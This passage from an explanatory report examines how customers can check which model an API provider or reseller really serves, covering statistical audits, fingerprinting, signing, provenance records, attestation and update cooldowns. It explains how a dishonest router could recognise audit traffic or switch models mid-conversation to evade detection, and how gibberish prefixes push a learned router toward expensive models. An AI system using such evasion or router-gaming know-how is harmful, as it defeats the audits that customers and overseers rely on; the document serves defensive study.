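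These were established companies, not resellers. The result doesn't show why their answers differed. Only two of the nine had disclosed changes that alter a model's output. One of the two, Together AI, had disclosed compression but passed every test. The paper declares that Liang co-founded Together. The researchers shared nothing with any provider before publication.

### How many answers a test needs

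Suppose the true model gives a certain answer to a question 60% of the time and a substitute gives it 40% of the time. Write p for the true model's rate and q for the API's rate. The usual approximation for the number of answers needed from each source is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of failing an honest provider, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. If the substitute model answers every request, n = 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 94.

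If the provider diverts only one request in five, the API's rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to four, and because the formula squares the gap, the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers.

| Share of requests diverted | Rate at the API | Answers needed from each source |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 94 |
| 50% | 50% | 385 |
| 20% | 56% | 2,400 |
| 10% | 58% | 9,500 |
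| 5% | 59% | 38,000 |

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this kind of partial diversion "dilution". It helps a dishonest provider avoid detection, but the less the provider diverts, the less money it saves. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of the answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions, the MMD test's power dropped to about 5%, the same rate at which an honest provider would fail the test.

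Auditors can use fewer samples than this table lists if they choose questions on which the two models' answers differ more. If the true model gives a particular answer 90% of the time and the substitute gives it 40% of the time, roughly ten samples from each are enough to tell them apart. Auditors can also measure the true model once, very precisely, and reuse the result. In the 60% and 40% example, this cuts the number of answers needed from the suspect API by about half.

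### Honest servers that fail

Two servers running the same weights can give different answers to the same prompt because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would still give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many customers' requests they are processing together. The effect is usually tiny, but when two next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then be different.

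Cai and colleagues found exact comparison of outputs useless for checking which model a provider serves. They set several API services and their own machines to always choose the most likely next token, which in theory removes all randomness. Over 100 prompts to two small models, the services' outputs never exactly matched the local ones.

Statistical tests tolerate only some of this variation. Zhu and colleagues compared the same weights on two kinds of Nvidia graphics card. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the MMD test wrongly flagged a difference in 14.2% of trials for Llama, 13.8% for Mistral and 8.4% for Gemma. It also flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral every time. The service had left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. Restoring the space reduced the rate to 21%.

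Some differences are faults that customers would want to know about. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight model Kimi K2, found that other companies' versions of it differed significantly in how well they called tools. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures how closely a vendor's model matches Moonshot's own in when it calls a tool, and how often its calls have the required format. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of that verifier, replays a fixed set of conversations and compares each vendor's response with a stored one from Moonshot's API.

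At least some of the trouble came from chat templates. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. It mainly recommends using copies of Kimi K2 that include certain corrections to the chat template. A vendor that downloaded the model before those corrections could therefore have served the right weights and still performed badly.

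Moonshot AI says in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that it works with the makers of vLLM and two similar programs to fix such faults, and that it gives vendors early access so they can test before release. It also plans a permanent public ranking of vendors. Moonshot competes with these vendors and uses its own service as the standard, but the weights and the basic tests are public, so a vendor can check a score it disputes.

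### Checking answers against the weights

An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate how likely the model is to write a given answer. Zhu and colleagues' rank-based test uses this. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, they request one answer from the API and generate 100 with their own copy of the model. They then rank all 101 by how far down the model's list of likely next tokens each chosen token was. If the API matches the local copy, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its answers across the prompts bunch together at one end or in the middle, the API's output distribution differs from the local copy's.

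The researchers varied the share of diverted requests from none to all and averaged the test's statistical power. The averages for detecting 4-bit compression were 0.39 for Gemma, 0.64 for Llama and 0.59 for Mistral, all higher than for the MMD test. Hidden jailbreak prompts were easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. But for 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the average was 0.049, no better than guessing.

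Customers may not lose much from a change this small. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, at full precision and 77.8% in an 8-bit format. However, Moonshot found that long mathematical answers reveal compression faults that short benchmarks miss, so it includes them in its tests.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the false alarms. It first adjusts for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because many honest differences look like small changes in temperature. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and compares the count with those from a range of legitimate set-ups. All 26 plain honest endpoints met its false alarm criterion, and it detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. Having the weights greatly reduces the number of requests needed, since the single question in the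 worked example would need 9,500.

Some APIs also report the probabilities of the tokens they output, which an auditor can compare with those from the reference copy. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method, but the provider decides whether to provide these probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI showed probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic showed none.

None of these methods works for closed models such as GPT or Claude, because outsiders don't have the weights and so can't calculate what the true model would have done. They can only compare a provider's API with the developer's official one. This costs money, and the developer may change the model without notice. Many of the people who most need an audit would also have trouble making the comparison. The company in the example can't buy from the third provider directly, so somebody elsewhere would have to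 collect the reference answers and share them.

### Closed models bought from resellers

The best-known audit of this market is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the CISPA study mentioned earlier. The researchers traced the use of the study's 17 unofficial APIs to 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed venues. Between September and December 2025, they tested eight models at each of three of the most popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints.

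The study's main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a set of carefully chosen questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the closest match was the wrong model. Three more matched the right model but were unusually far from it.

Six of the 11 matches pointed to a smaller or less capable model than the customer had ordered, such as Qwen2.5-7B in place of GPT-4o mini, or DeepSeek's ordinary chat model in place of its reasoning model. Four pointed to a larger or newer model, including GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A reseller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer ordered, so some of these matches may be mistakes. However, one reseller charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and seemed to deliver Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could still be profitable.

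Two resellers' "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but the resellers were probably not serving that model. Their "GPT-5" scored only two to eight percentage points below the real GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, whereas Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved just 3.33% of the problems. The resellers might have used a stronger model that wasn't in the tool's library, or changed GPT-5's behaviour enough to cause a false match.

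Zhang and colleagues checked their tools on six endpoints they had set up, three serving the model they named and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine cases and missed 5% of the substitutions. The MMD test wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 genuine endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so 11 failures can't all be false alarms. But three kinds of substitution are a small sample of what resellers might do, and the researchers say a mismatch doesn't establish intent.

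A correct match can also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had switched off or shortened the model's reasoning to save money. Three separate businesses are unlikely to have done this to the same degree by chance, so they may have been buying from the same supplier, although the study can't show that.

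Price did not predict quality. Using resellers could have distorted the papers' results as well as wasted money. Under one jailbreak method, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. A safety researcher who tested the model through a reseller would have reported it as safer than it was.

Newer audits cost less, partly because they request very short answers. When asked for a random number, a model tends to return certain numbers more often than others, and these numbers differ between models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from such single-token answers. *KBF* (2026) instead uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model makes its own repeatable mistakes. In its tests of real routers, most of the mismatches involved expensive closed models.

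Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test a provider with five simple prompts, such as a request to choose a number, letter or colour, and send each one 50 times. They compare how often each answer appears with a stored set of 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted source, usually the official API. In a trial with 16 models, the method could tell the claimed model from the actual one in nearly all of the 240 possible pairs. For the four models they examined most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

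The method can also estimate the share of requests answered by a substitute model, which would help a customer check whether a provider uses its declared fallback model as rarely as it claims. Miao and colleagues tested this part only in simulations. They also found that small changes to the settings or system prompt could make an unchanged model fail the audit. A failed audit therefore means that the service differs from the official one, but it doesn't show how.

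### Providers that recognise the test

A provider that can recognise an auditor's requests can send those to the model it names and everything else to a cheaper one. Published benchmarks are easy to recognise because the provider can keep a list of their questions. Repeated requests, such as asking for a random colour 50 times, are also easy to spot. Miao and colleagues combine their five test results by giving most weight to the strongest evidence, so the audit can still succeed if the router recognises only some of the questions. If it recognises all five tests, the audit can't show which model ordinary users get.

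The rank-based test is harder for a provider to spot because it sends ordinary user prompts, each only once. But Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a provider that knows how it works. A provider could also decide which model to serve based on the account rather than the prompts, giving new customers the true model for the first week, just as the router described earlier injected code only after 50 requests.

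*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes another gap in most audits, which ask a single question in a fresh conversation. They could miss a router that starts a conversation with the true model and switches to a substitute later. The switch is harder to detect because the substitute tends to take on the true model's identity when that model's text is still in the history. Coding agents have long conversations, which would give a router plenty of chances to switch models.

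Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price lists. A badge shows at most that the service passed one test on one day. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing a few test questions into normal traffic every day or every few thousand requests, and keeping the raw responses. This makes evasion harder but not impossible. Stronger assurance requires the provider's cooperation, for example through hardware attestation or cryptographic proofs.

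### Attacks on learned routers

Some customers agree to let a learned router choose the model. The router scores each request's difficulty and sends only hard requests to an expensive model. There is then no single named model to test for, and the customer, rather than the provider, may be the one who cheats.

*Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can raise a router's score for a question by putting gibberish in front of it. The attacker starts with ten tokens and repeatedly replaces them, one at a time, with whichever token raises the score most. Only the added text is scored during this search, so the same text can be reused with other questions.

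In tests on four routers whose inner workings the attacker knew, the added text moved an average of 91% of the MMLU questions that would have gone to the cheap model to the expensive one. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average was 98%. Longer text might work better, but it can also spoil the answer.

The operator pays for this if it charges a flat price, and the customer pays if someone else slips the text into the customer's prompts. The operator could filter out gibberish, but an attacker could then search for text that reads more naturally. A spending limit for each customer is cruder but doesn't depend on recognising the text. The operator can also watch for accounts whose questions suddenly all seem difficult.

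## What signatures, provenance records and attestation prove

A verification tool reports whether values match. Concluding anything more from a match, such as that a package is safe to install, requires assumptions about who recorded a hash, who could use a key or what happened on a build machine. When LiteLLM's pipeline published malware in October 2026, the image's signature was valid and PyPI accepted the upload, but the assumption that only LiteLLM's staff could direct the release workflow was false.

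### Hashes, stored keys and workflow identities

Hash pinning needs the fewest assumptions. With pip's --require-hashes option, a developer lists the hash of every package file, including those of transitive dependencies, and pip rejects any file that doesn't match. The recorded hash has to come from an uncompromised file. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, suggests copying the hash from the package's page on PyPI. Anyone who did this for LiteLLM 1.107.0 during the hour and 44 minutes it was on PyPI would have pinned the malicious file.

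Users who check signatures need only one public key instead of a new hash for every release. From version 1.83.0 until November 2026, LiteLLM signed its Docker images with a stored key, using a program called cosign. A valid signature shows that somebody used LiteLLM's private key on that exact image. Since the October attack, LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* has told users to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. Users can't rely on the signer for the publication date, because an attacker with the key could backdate an image. Cosign normally enters each signature in Rekor, a public log that adds its own time to every entry.

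Rekor is part of Sigstore, a set of free signing services maintained by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). With Sigstore, a project can sign its releases without storing a private key:

1. The release workflow starts, and GitHub gives it a signed token stating its repository, workflow file, branch and commit.
2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore's certificate authority.
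3. The authority checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to the workflow's identity.
4. The program signs the file's hash, enters the signature in Rekor and discards the private key.

The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, confirms that the signature entered the log while the certificate was valid, and compares the identity with the expected one. For LiteLLM's current images, the expected identity is the release.yml workflow on the main branch of the BerriAI/project-releaser repository. LiteLLM advises users to require this exact identity because a looser pattern might accept a signature from another branch or workflow.

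Keyless signing would probably not have stopped the October attacker, who could change and run the release workflow. The attacker needed to switch off branch protection, which suggests that they overwrote the workflow on the main branch. If so, a keyless signature on version 1.107.0 would have carried the same identity that LiteLLM now tells users to require.

Some users can't easily enforce the check. According to LiteLLM's guide, Google's Binary Authorization cannot verify keyless signatures, and AWS doesn't natively verify cosign signatures when it deploys an image. Sigstore's controller for Kubernetes can verify both, but it accepts an image if any one of the listed keys or identities matches, so a company that lists LiteLLM's stored key for older LiteLLM images has to remove that key later.

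### Signing a model made of several files

A model needs a single signature that covers all the files in its folder. Suppose the company in the example downloads a model with two weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker who controlled a mirror could combine this month's weights with last year's faulty template, and every signature would still be valid.

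OpenSSF's model-signing specification, published in 2025, prevents this with a manifest. The signing program calculates a hash for each of the five files and lists the hashes beside the file names. It then combines the hashes into one hash for the whole model, signs the list and saves the result as a separate file. The signer can use Sigstore, a stored key or a conventional certificate.

To verify the model, the company's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the five files on its own disk and compares the hashes with the list. Verification fails if a file is changed or missing. It also fails if there is an extra file, unless the user has told the program to ignore unsigned files. That default is worth keeping, because an attacker may only need to add one Python file. A model with 70 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each occupies 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at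 one gigabyte per second takes a little over two minutes.

A company that verifies the publisher's signature knows that it has the set of files the publisher signed. An attacker could still supply a complete older version, so the company also has to check which version it received. An honest publisher can also unknowingly sign weights that contain a backdoor.

The original publisher's signature also stops matching once anyone changes the weight files, for example by compressing the model. Whoever made the compressed copy can sign it, but that signature proves only who published the copy. Users have to trust that person's claim about which base model it came from, unless somebody repeats the conversion and gets the same files.

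### Provenance records and their levels

A provenance record also describes how an artifact was built. SLSA, an OpenSSF framework for rating such records, has three build levels. Level 1 requires a record to exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing credentials.

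The May 2026 attack on TanStack exploited the gap between levels 2 and 3. The attackers published 84 malicious packages, each with a valid provenance record naming the correct repository, workflow and branch. Several reports described these records as level 3, which SLSA (2026) disputes. Level 3 would have ruled out the poisoned build cache and the theft of the identity token.

SLSA's argument is sound for this attack, although the project has an interest in showing that its standard would have worked. SLSA acknowledges the argument's limits. The standard doesn't cover the dangerous workflow setting that let the attackers in. On GitHub, projects reach level 3 by using a shared workflow, so their users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

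A PyPI publish attestation contains much less than a full provenance record. It identifies the file by name and hash, and the example in PyPI's *Producing attestations* has an empty field where a provenance record would describe the build. Information about the file's origin comes from the signing certificate, which identifies the workflow that published it.

Requiring an attestation from the project's workflow can catch an upload made outside the pipeline. PyPI (2026) attributes LiteLLM's malicious March versions to an exposed API token. Someone uploading with such a token from their own computer can't produce that attestation. If LiteLLM had already been publishing attestations, a user who required them would have rejected both March versions. The same requirement would have stopped the fake Mistral SDK in May, provided Mistral's ordinary releases had attestations.

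### Checking the October release

The PyPI attestation for LiteLLM 1.107.0 would probably not have helped anyone. It very likely named BerriAI/project-releaser, the repository that holds LiteLLM's release automation, because the upload came through the approved workflow. PyPI's *Package for LiteLLM Enterprise features* shows that a sister package's attestation names a workflow in that repository, and a test package called litellm_dev has the same publisher.

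A publish attestation would have accurately recorded that the workflow ran in project-releaser. One of the workflow's steps fetched the source code from the lookalike repository, Berri-AI/litellm, but a publish attestation doesn't record such steps, so the lookalike's name wouldn't appear in it.

A user who expected project-releaser would therefore have accepted the malware. Requiring BerriAI/litellm, the repository with the source code, would have blocked the malware, but also every genuine release from the same workflow. Comparing the attestation with the previous version's wouldn't have helped either, since both would list the same publisher.

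Help Net Security reports that the Docker image's build records named Berri-AI/litellm as the source. A program that checked this field for an exact match with BerriAI/litellm would have rejected the image, though a person might well have missed the extra hyphen. The cosign commands in LiteLLM's guide would not have revealed the mismatch, because they check who signed the image, not which source repository its build records name.

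Even the exact check would have caught this attacker only because of how the attack was set up. The attacker had an owner's control over LiteLLM's repositories and could have put the malicious code on a branch of the real one, so that the build records correctly named BerriAI/litellm. The attacker could perhaps also have falsified the repository name in those records, since the altered workflow controlled the build.

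Independent rebuilding is a stronger test. SLSA describes rebuilders, who build a package from its public source on their own machines and compare the result with the published file. A rebuilt copy of version 1.107.0 would have lacked the malicious start-up files found in the published one. The comparison is simplest when the same source always produces an identical file, which many projects can't yet guarantee.

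### Valid records on other malicious packages

Attackers published several other malicious npm packages with valid provenance in 2026. The table shows which check might have exposed them.

| Case | What the record named | Check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, May | The correct repository, workflow and branch | An alert when a failed workflow run publishes a package |
| Red Hat, June | A throwaway branch | A rule accepting only the release branch |
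| keyv, August | The real repository and workflow | No check of the provenance record alone |
| dforge-mcp, September | The real repository and the attacker's commit | An alert when somebody changes the release workflow |

Attackers published more than 30 malicious npm packages without touching Red Hat's protected main branch. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that npm's trusted publishing checked the workflow's file name but not its branch. Nobody checked the packages' provenance records, which showed the wrong branch.

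A stricter rule would not have caught the attack on keyv, a caching library with about 127 million weekly downloads. According to the SC Media commentary *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, someone took over the maintainer's GitHub account, added malicious code to the main branch and released it in the normal way. Within hours the malware had spread to more than 1,280 packages.

The dforge-mcp attacker also used a maintainer's account. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports the security firm CloudSEK's finding that the attacker altered three lines so that any change to the main branch would start a release. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow to publish without approval. The malicious version was the latest for less than 36 minutes, and it would have passed npm's signature check.

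The keyv and dforge-mcp attacks showed that attackers can use a compromised developer account to publish malware despite trusted publishing. Mozilla.ai's guide, written after LiteLLM's March compromise, claimed that this was impossible and that trusted publishing "eliminates the attack vector entirely."

### The flaw in npm's trusted publishing

In October 2026, Bloom Security disclosed a way to publish under another project's name without stealing anything. GitHub's identity tokens contain both a repository's name and its permanent number, but npm checked only the name. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a package's repository, the old name could become available. An attacker could then register that name, add a workflow with the expected file name and receive permission to publish the package.

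Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that the flaw exposed more than 1,500 packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own package but doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The flaw also undermined provenance checks. A malicious release would have had a valid record naming the attacker's repository, which now had the name users expected. Users could have noticed the change only by comparing the repository's permanent number with the one in an earlier record. PyPI's version of trusted publishing checks the owner's permanent number as well as the name, which blocks this attack when a stranger takes over an abandoned account name.

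Bloom reported the problem on 6 June, and GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix on 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent identity. In its statement to Help Net Security, GitHub didn't say whether the fix also covered configurations that had published before the change, so maintainers who have moved a repository should check theirs.

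Bloom argues that coding agents increase the danger because they install so many packages without review. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This shows that agents do choose such packages, but it isn't evidence that anyone had hijacked that one.

### Bills of materials for AI

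A bill of materials lists a product's components. SPDX and CycloneDX are the dominant formats. CycloneDX added support for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX added profiles for AI systems and datasets in 2024. An entry for a model can include its version, hash, licence, base model and training data.

Such a list proves very little on its own, because it contains whatever its author declared, but it is useful for searching. When LiteLLM's March versions turned out to be malicious, a company with complete lists for its software could have found within minutes which products included them, even as transitive dependencies. An incomplete list could have made an affected product look safe.

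A tool can list a product's packages from the installed files, but it can't work out from the weights which datasets the developer used. A signature on the list shows who made the claim about training data and that nobody has edited it since. The list can also go out of date if the product calls a hosted model, because the provider can change the model without renaming it.

### Attestation of running systems

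Signed files and lists can't show what is running on someone else's server. Remote attestation tries to, using processors that encrypt part of their memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. A typical exchange works as follows:

1. The server starts the model software in a protected virtual machine, and the processor records hashes of what it loaded.
2. The software creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one in the protected memory.
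3. The customer sends a random number. The processor returns a signed report containing the software hashes, this number and a hash of the public key. The graphics chip produces a report of its own.
4. The customer checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers and that the software hashes match published values, then encrypts the prompt with the public key.

The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. If the checks succeed, the customer has good reason to believe that only the reported software can decrypt the prompt. The report also identifies the model only if the measured software checks the hash of the weights it loads. Somebody also has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the published hashes.

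*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, a 2024 benchmark, found that confidential computing added a performance overhead of less than 7% for most typical language-model requests and close to zero for large models. The GPU itself computes at normal speed, and the overhead comes mainly from encrypting data moving to and from it.

Attestation also assumes that the hardware is secure, which is harder to justify. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on this hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between the memory and the rest of the computer. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same memory address to the same ciphertext, which gave the researchers patterns to exploit. WireTap worked on older DDR4 memory and TEE.fail on the newer DDR5, with equipment costing less than $1,000.

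The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks could extract the secret keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can run ordinary, unprotected software and still produce a report that passes every check. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines the protection of Nvidia's graphics chips.

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks like these outside the scope of their products' protection. That is reasonable if the customer fears a remote intruder, who can't insert a device into the server. It is less reassuring for an API router, because the customer wants protection from the operator, who may own the server. Even the security of the enclave-based router that Xie and colleagues built would depend on who has physical access to the machine. Renting protected servers from a large cloud company would help, since the router's operator would then have no physical access, but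 the customer would have to trust the cloud company's staff.

### Mathematical proofs of inference

A provider can also prove which model it ran without any special hardware. It first publishes a commitment to the weights, W, which is a short value c that fixes the weights without revealing them. For a prompt x and an answer y, it then proves the statement

"I know weights W such that Com(W) = c and f(W, x) = y"

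where Com is the function that calculates the commitment and f is the model's calculation. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof, because the customer learns that the statement is true but nothing else about W. A provider that used a cheaper model couldn't produce a valid proof, unless it broke the underlying cryptography.

Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output are slow to generate. *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof, smaller than 200 kilobytes, for a model with 13 billion parameters. An ordinary pass through a model of that size takes well under a second on a comparable chip, so proving the result took thousands of times as long as calculating it. *zkGPT* (2025) needed less than 25 seconds, but for GPT-2, a model about a hundred times smaller. At these speeds, a provider could prove an occasional answer for an auditor, but not every step of a coding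 agent's work.

The customer also has to know that c belongs to the named model. Anyone can calculate c from open weights, but for a closed model the customer has to trust the developer's statement. If the model samples its output at random, the proof also has to cover the random numbers, or the provider could pick the ones that give the answer it wants. The proof does not hide the prompt from the provider.

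*TOPLOC* (2025) is faster but lacks this mathematical certainty. The provider stores a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and an auditor with the same weights recalculates it. In the paper's tests, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. It suits open-weight models, for which statistical audits would need many requests.

### Signed responses

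The company that reaches its third provider through an API router mostly needs to know that the router hasn't altered the answers. The provider signatures that Liu and colleagues recommend would be enough to show this and would take almost no computation. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard published in 2024, already defines how to sign selected parts of a web message.

The provider should sign a hash of the request it received, together with the full response (including any tool calls), the model's name and a random number chosen by the customer. If the signature left out the tool calls, the router could still add a command. Without the request hash, the router could insert a hidden instruction into the prompt and pass on the provider's genuine answer to it. The agent would compare the signed hash with a hash of the request it sent, and refuse to run any tool call until it had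 verified the whole signature.

Many routers translate requests and responses between providers' formats, which is legitimate but would invalidate the signature. The router would also have to pass along the original messages, so that the agent could check them and do the translation itself. Resellers who substitute a cheaper model or use stolen accounts would have little reason to cooperate, but if providers signed by default, a missing signature would be a warning sign.

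A signed model name would also prevent a router from passing off one provider's model as another's, but the provider could still lie about the model.

### How widely people use these tools

Adoption is growing fastest where developers don't have to do anything. When PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, about 20,000 packages could produce them without any changes, according to Willison's *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. PyPI's review of 2025 reported attestations on 17% of that year's uploads. On npm, Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* examined only 27 of the most popular packages, so its result is weak evidence about the rest of npm. Commit's tool also detects provenance records, which aren't quite the same as trusted publishing.

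These figures are counts of signers, but the protection depends on how many users verify signatures, which is harder to measure. When PyPI introduced attestations, pip didn't check them during installation, and npm users have to run a separate command to check signatures.

Model signing has fewer prominent users. Nvidia has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. A company that required signatures on every model today would probably have to exclude much of what is on Hugging Face, or verify the files itself and sign them for internal use. Internal signing is sensible anyway, because it ensures the model in production is the one somebody tested.

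### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is the most demanding law in this area. It applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU and takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. Whether LiteLLM had to report that attack depends on whether its software counts as a commercial product on the EU market. The Act covers open-source software only when somebody supplies it commercially, and it places lighter duties on organisations that support such software on a non-profit basis.

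From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also draw up a bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. They don't have to publish it, but it must cover "at the very least" the product's top-level dependencies. A manufacturer could meet this minimum without listing LiteLLM if an agent framework had installed it as a transitive dependency, as happened to some of the March victims. The Act requires manufacturers to protect the integrity of their software and to check third-party components with due care, but it doesn't prescribe Sigstore, SLSA or any other tool.

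American rules have become looser. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a 2022 policy that required software suppliers to sign a standard declaration of secure practices before selling to federal agencies. Each agency can now decide what to ask for, including a software bill of materials. In August 2025, CISA published a draft list of the minimum contents of a bill of materials. The draft added a hash for each component, which lets users match an entry with an actual file.

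Guidance specific to AI is voluntary. In 2025, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies published a shared vision for AI bills of materials, with Germany and Italy leading the work. The same year, the American agencies NSA and CISA and several foreign partners recommended tracking where training data comes from and signing each revision. A developer that followed this advice could show which data it had approved for training, but a poisoned document approved by mistake would also receive a valid signature.

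## How far isolation and delayed updates limit the damage

Even if every check fails and the company is about to install a malicious package, load a tampered model or use a malicious router, it can still limit the damage. Delaying updates can keep the bad version off its machines for a few days, isolation can leave the malware with nothing to steal, and stolen keys can expire before anyone uses them if they are short-lived.

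Most of the evidence for these measures comes from considering how a past attack would have gone with one thing changed. LWN, a news site about free software, called LiteLLM's March compromise "a multi-level cascading failure". This method overstates the value of a defence that breaks one link in such a chain, because it assumes the attack would have stopped there, and attackers who meet an obstacle often look for a way round it. Controlled tests are rare and mostly cover related problems, such as the policy gates on tool calls described earlier.

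### Waiting before installing

An installer or update tool applies a cooldown by checking when each version came out, skipping any version younger than a set age and selecting the newest one that remains. If the registry removes a malicious version before it reaches that age, the tool never selects it. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) lists Dependabot (GitHub's update bot), pnpm, Yarn, Bun, npm and uv among the tools that added the feature in 2025 and 2026.

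PyPI withdrew both malicious LiteLLM releases within two hours, so a 24-hour cooldown on new releases would have kept them out. The same delay would have blocked the malicious versions of Nx and mistralai and the first malicious version of Ultralytics, which were all removed within about 12 hours. It would not have stopped torchtriton, which stayed available for about five days, or postmark-mcp, which stayed available for about a week.

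Datadog Security Labs calls a 12-hour delay "an aggressive lower bound" and says the usual advice is a week. Dependabot waits three days by default, which would have stopped the same five attacks as a 24-hour delay. A week would also have stopped torchtriton and perhaps postmark-mcp. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) also recommends a week, because it says registries remove most malicious versions within hours or days. Semgrep sells security tools, and neither its claim nor this count of seven attacks can include malware that nobody has noticed.

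A cooldown on Python packages doesn't delay other automatic updates. In October, a server that followed LiteLLM's "latest" Docker tag would have received the malicious image regardless of its pip settings. The Paperclip skills stayed malicious for 22 days, longer than any of these delays.

### Does somebody else have to be the victim?

If a delay works only because less careful people install the package first, it moves the harm onto them, and it would stop working if everyone waited. The essay *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* uses LiteLLM as an example. In a discussion under the same title, its author objects most to companies waiting two weeks while individuals install the package at once.

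The public alarm in the March attack came from a user whose computer had crashed, which seems to support the objection. But Sonatype reports in *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) that its scanner had blocked both versions within seconds of publication, though this is a vendor's claim about its own product. TecnoAndroid (2026) reports, second-hand, that several security firms spotted the malicious October release within six minutes.

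If the six-minute figure is right, the October release stayed on PyPI for about an hour and a half after scanners detected it. A cooldown would then mostly have given the registry time to act on that detection, which didn't depend on anyone installing the package. So the objection is weak for malware that scanners recognise.

The objection to cooldowns is stronger for malware that scanners miss. Datadog notes that code that doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover, and that patient attackers may delay their malware until the waiting period is over. Somebody then has to run the package before anyone learns what it does. In *on dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) rejects the claim that cooldowns stop most attacks and accepts only that they are easy to use.

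A better option, according to the essay, is for registries to hold every new release in a queue while scanners examine it, which would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. A critic in the same discussion replied that the registry would then have to decide, for every package it hosts, which emergency fixes could skip the queue. *gem.coop Tests Dependency Cooldowns as Package Ecosystems Move to Slow Down Attacks* (Gooding, 2026) describes a smaller experiment under way in Ruby, where a community-run package server applies the delay itself.

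### When the delayed version is the fix

Delaying updates also delays security fixes. LiteLLM released the fix for its SQL injection flaw on 19 April 2026, and the first recorded attack came on 26 April. A strict one-week cooldown would have held the fix back until the day of that attack, while a three-day cooldown would have let it through on 22 April. SC Media quotes Sysdig's Clark as saying that attackers took an average of 23 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 and now take hours.

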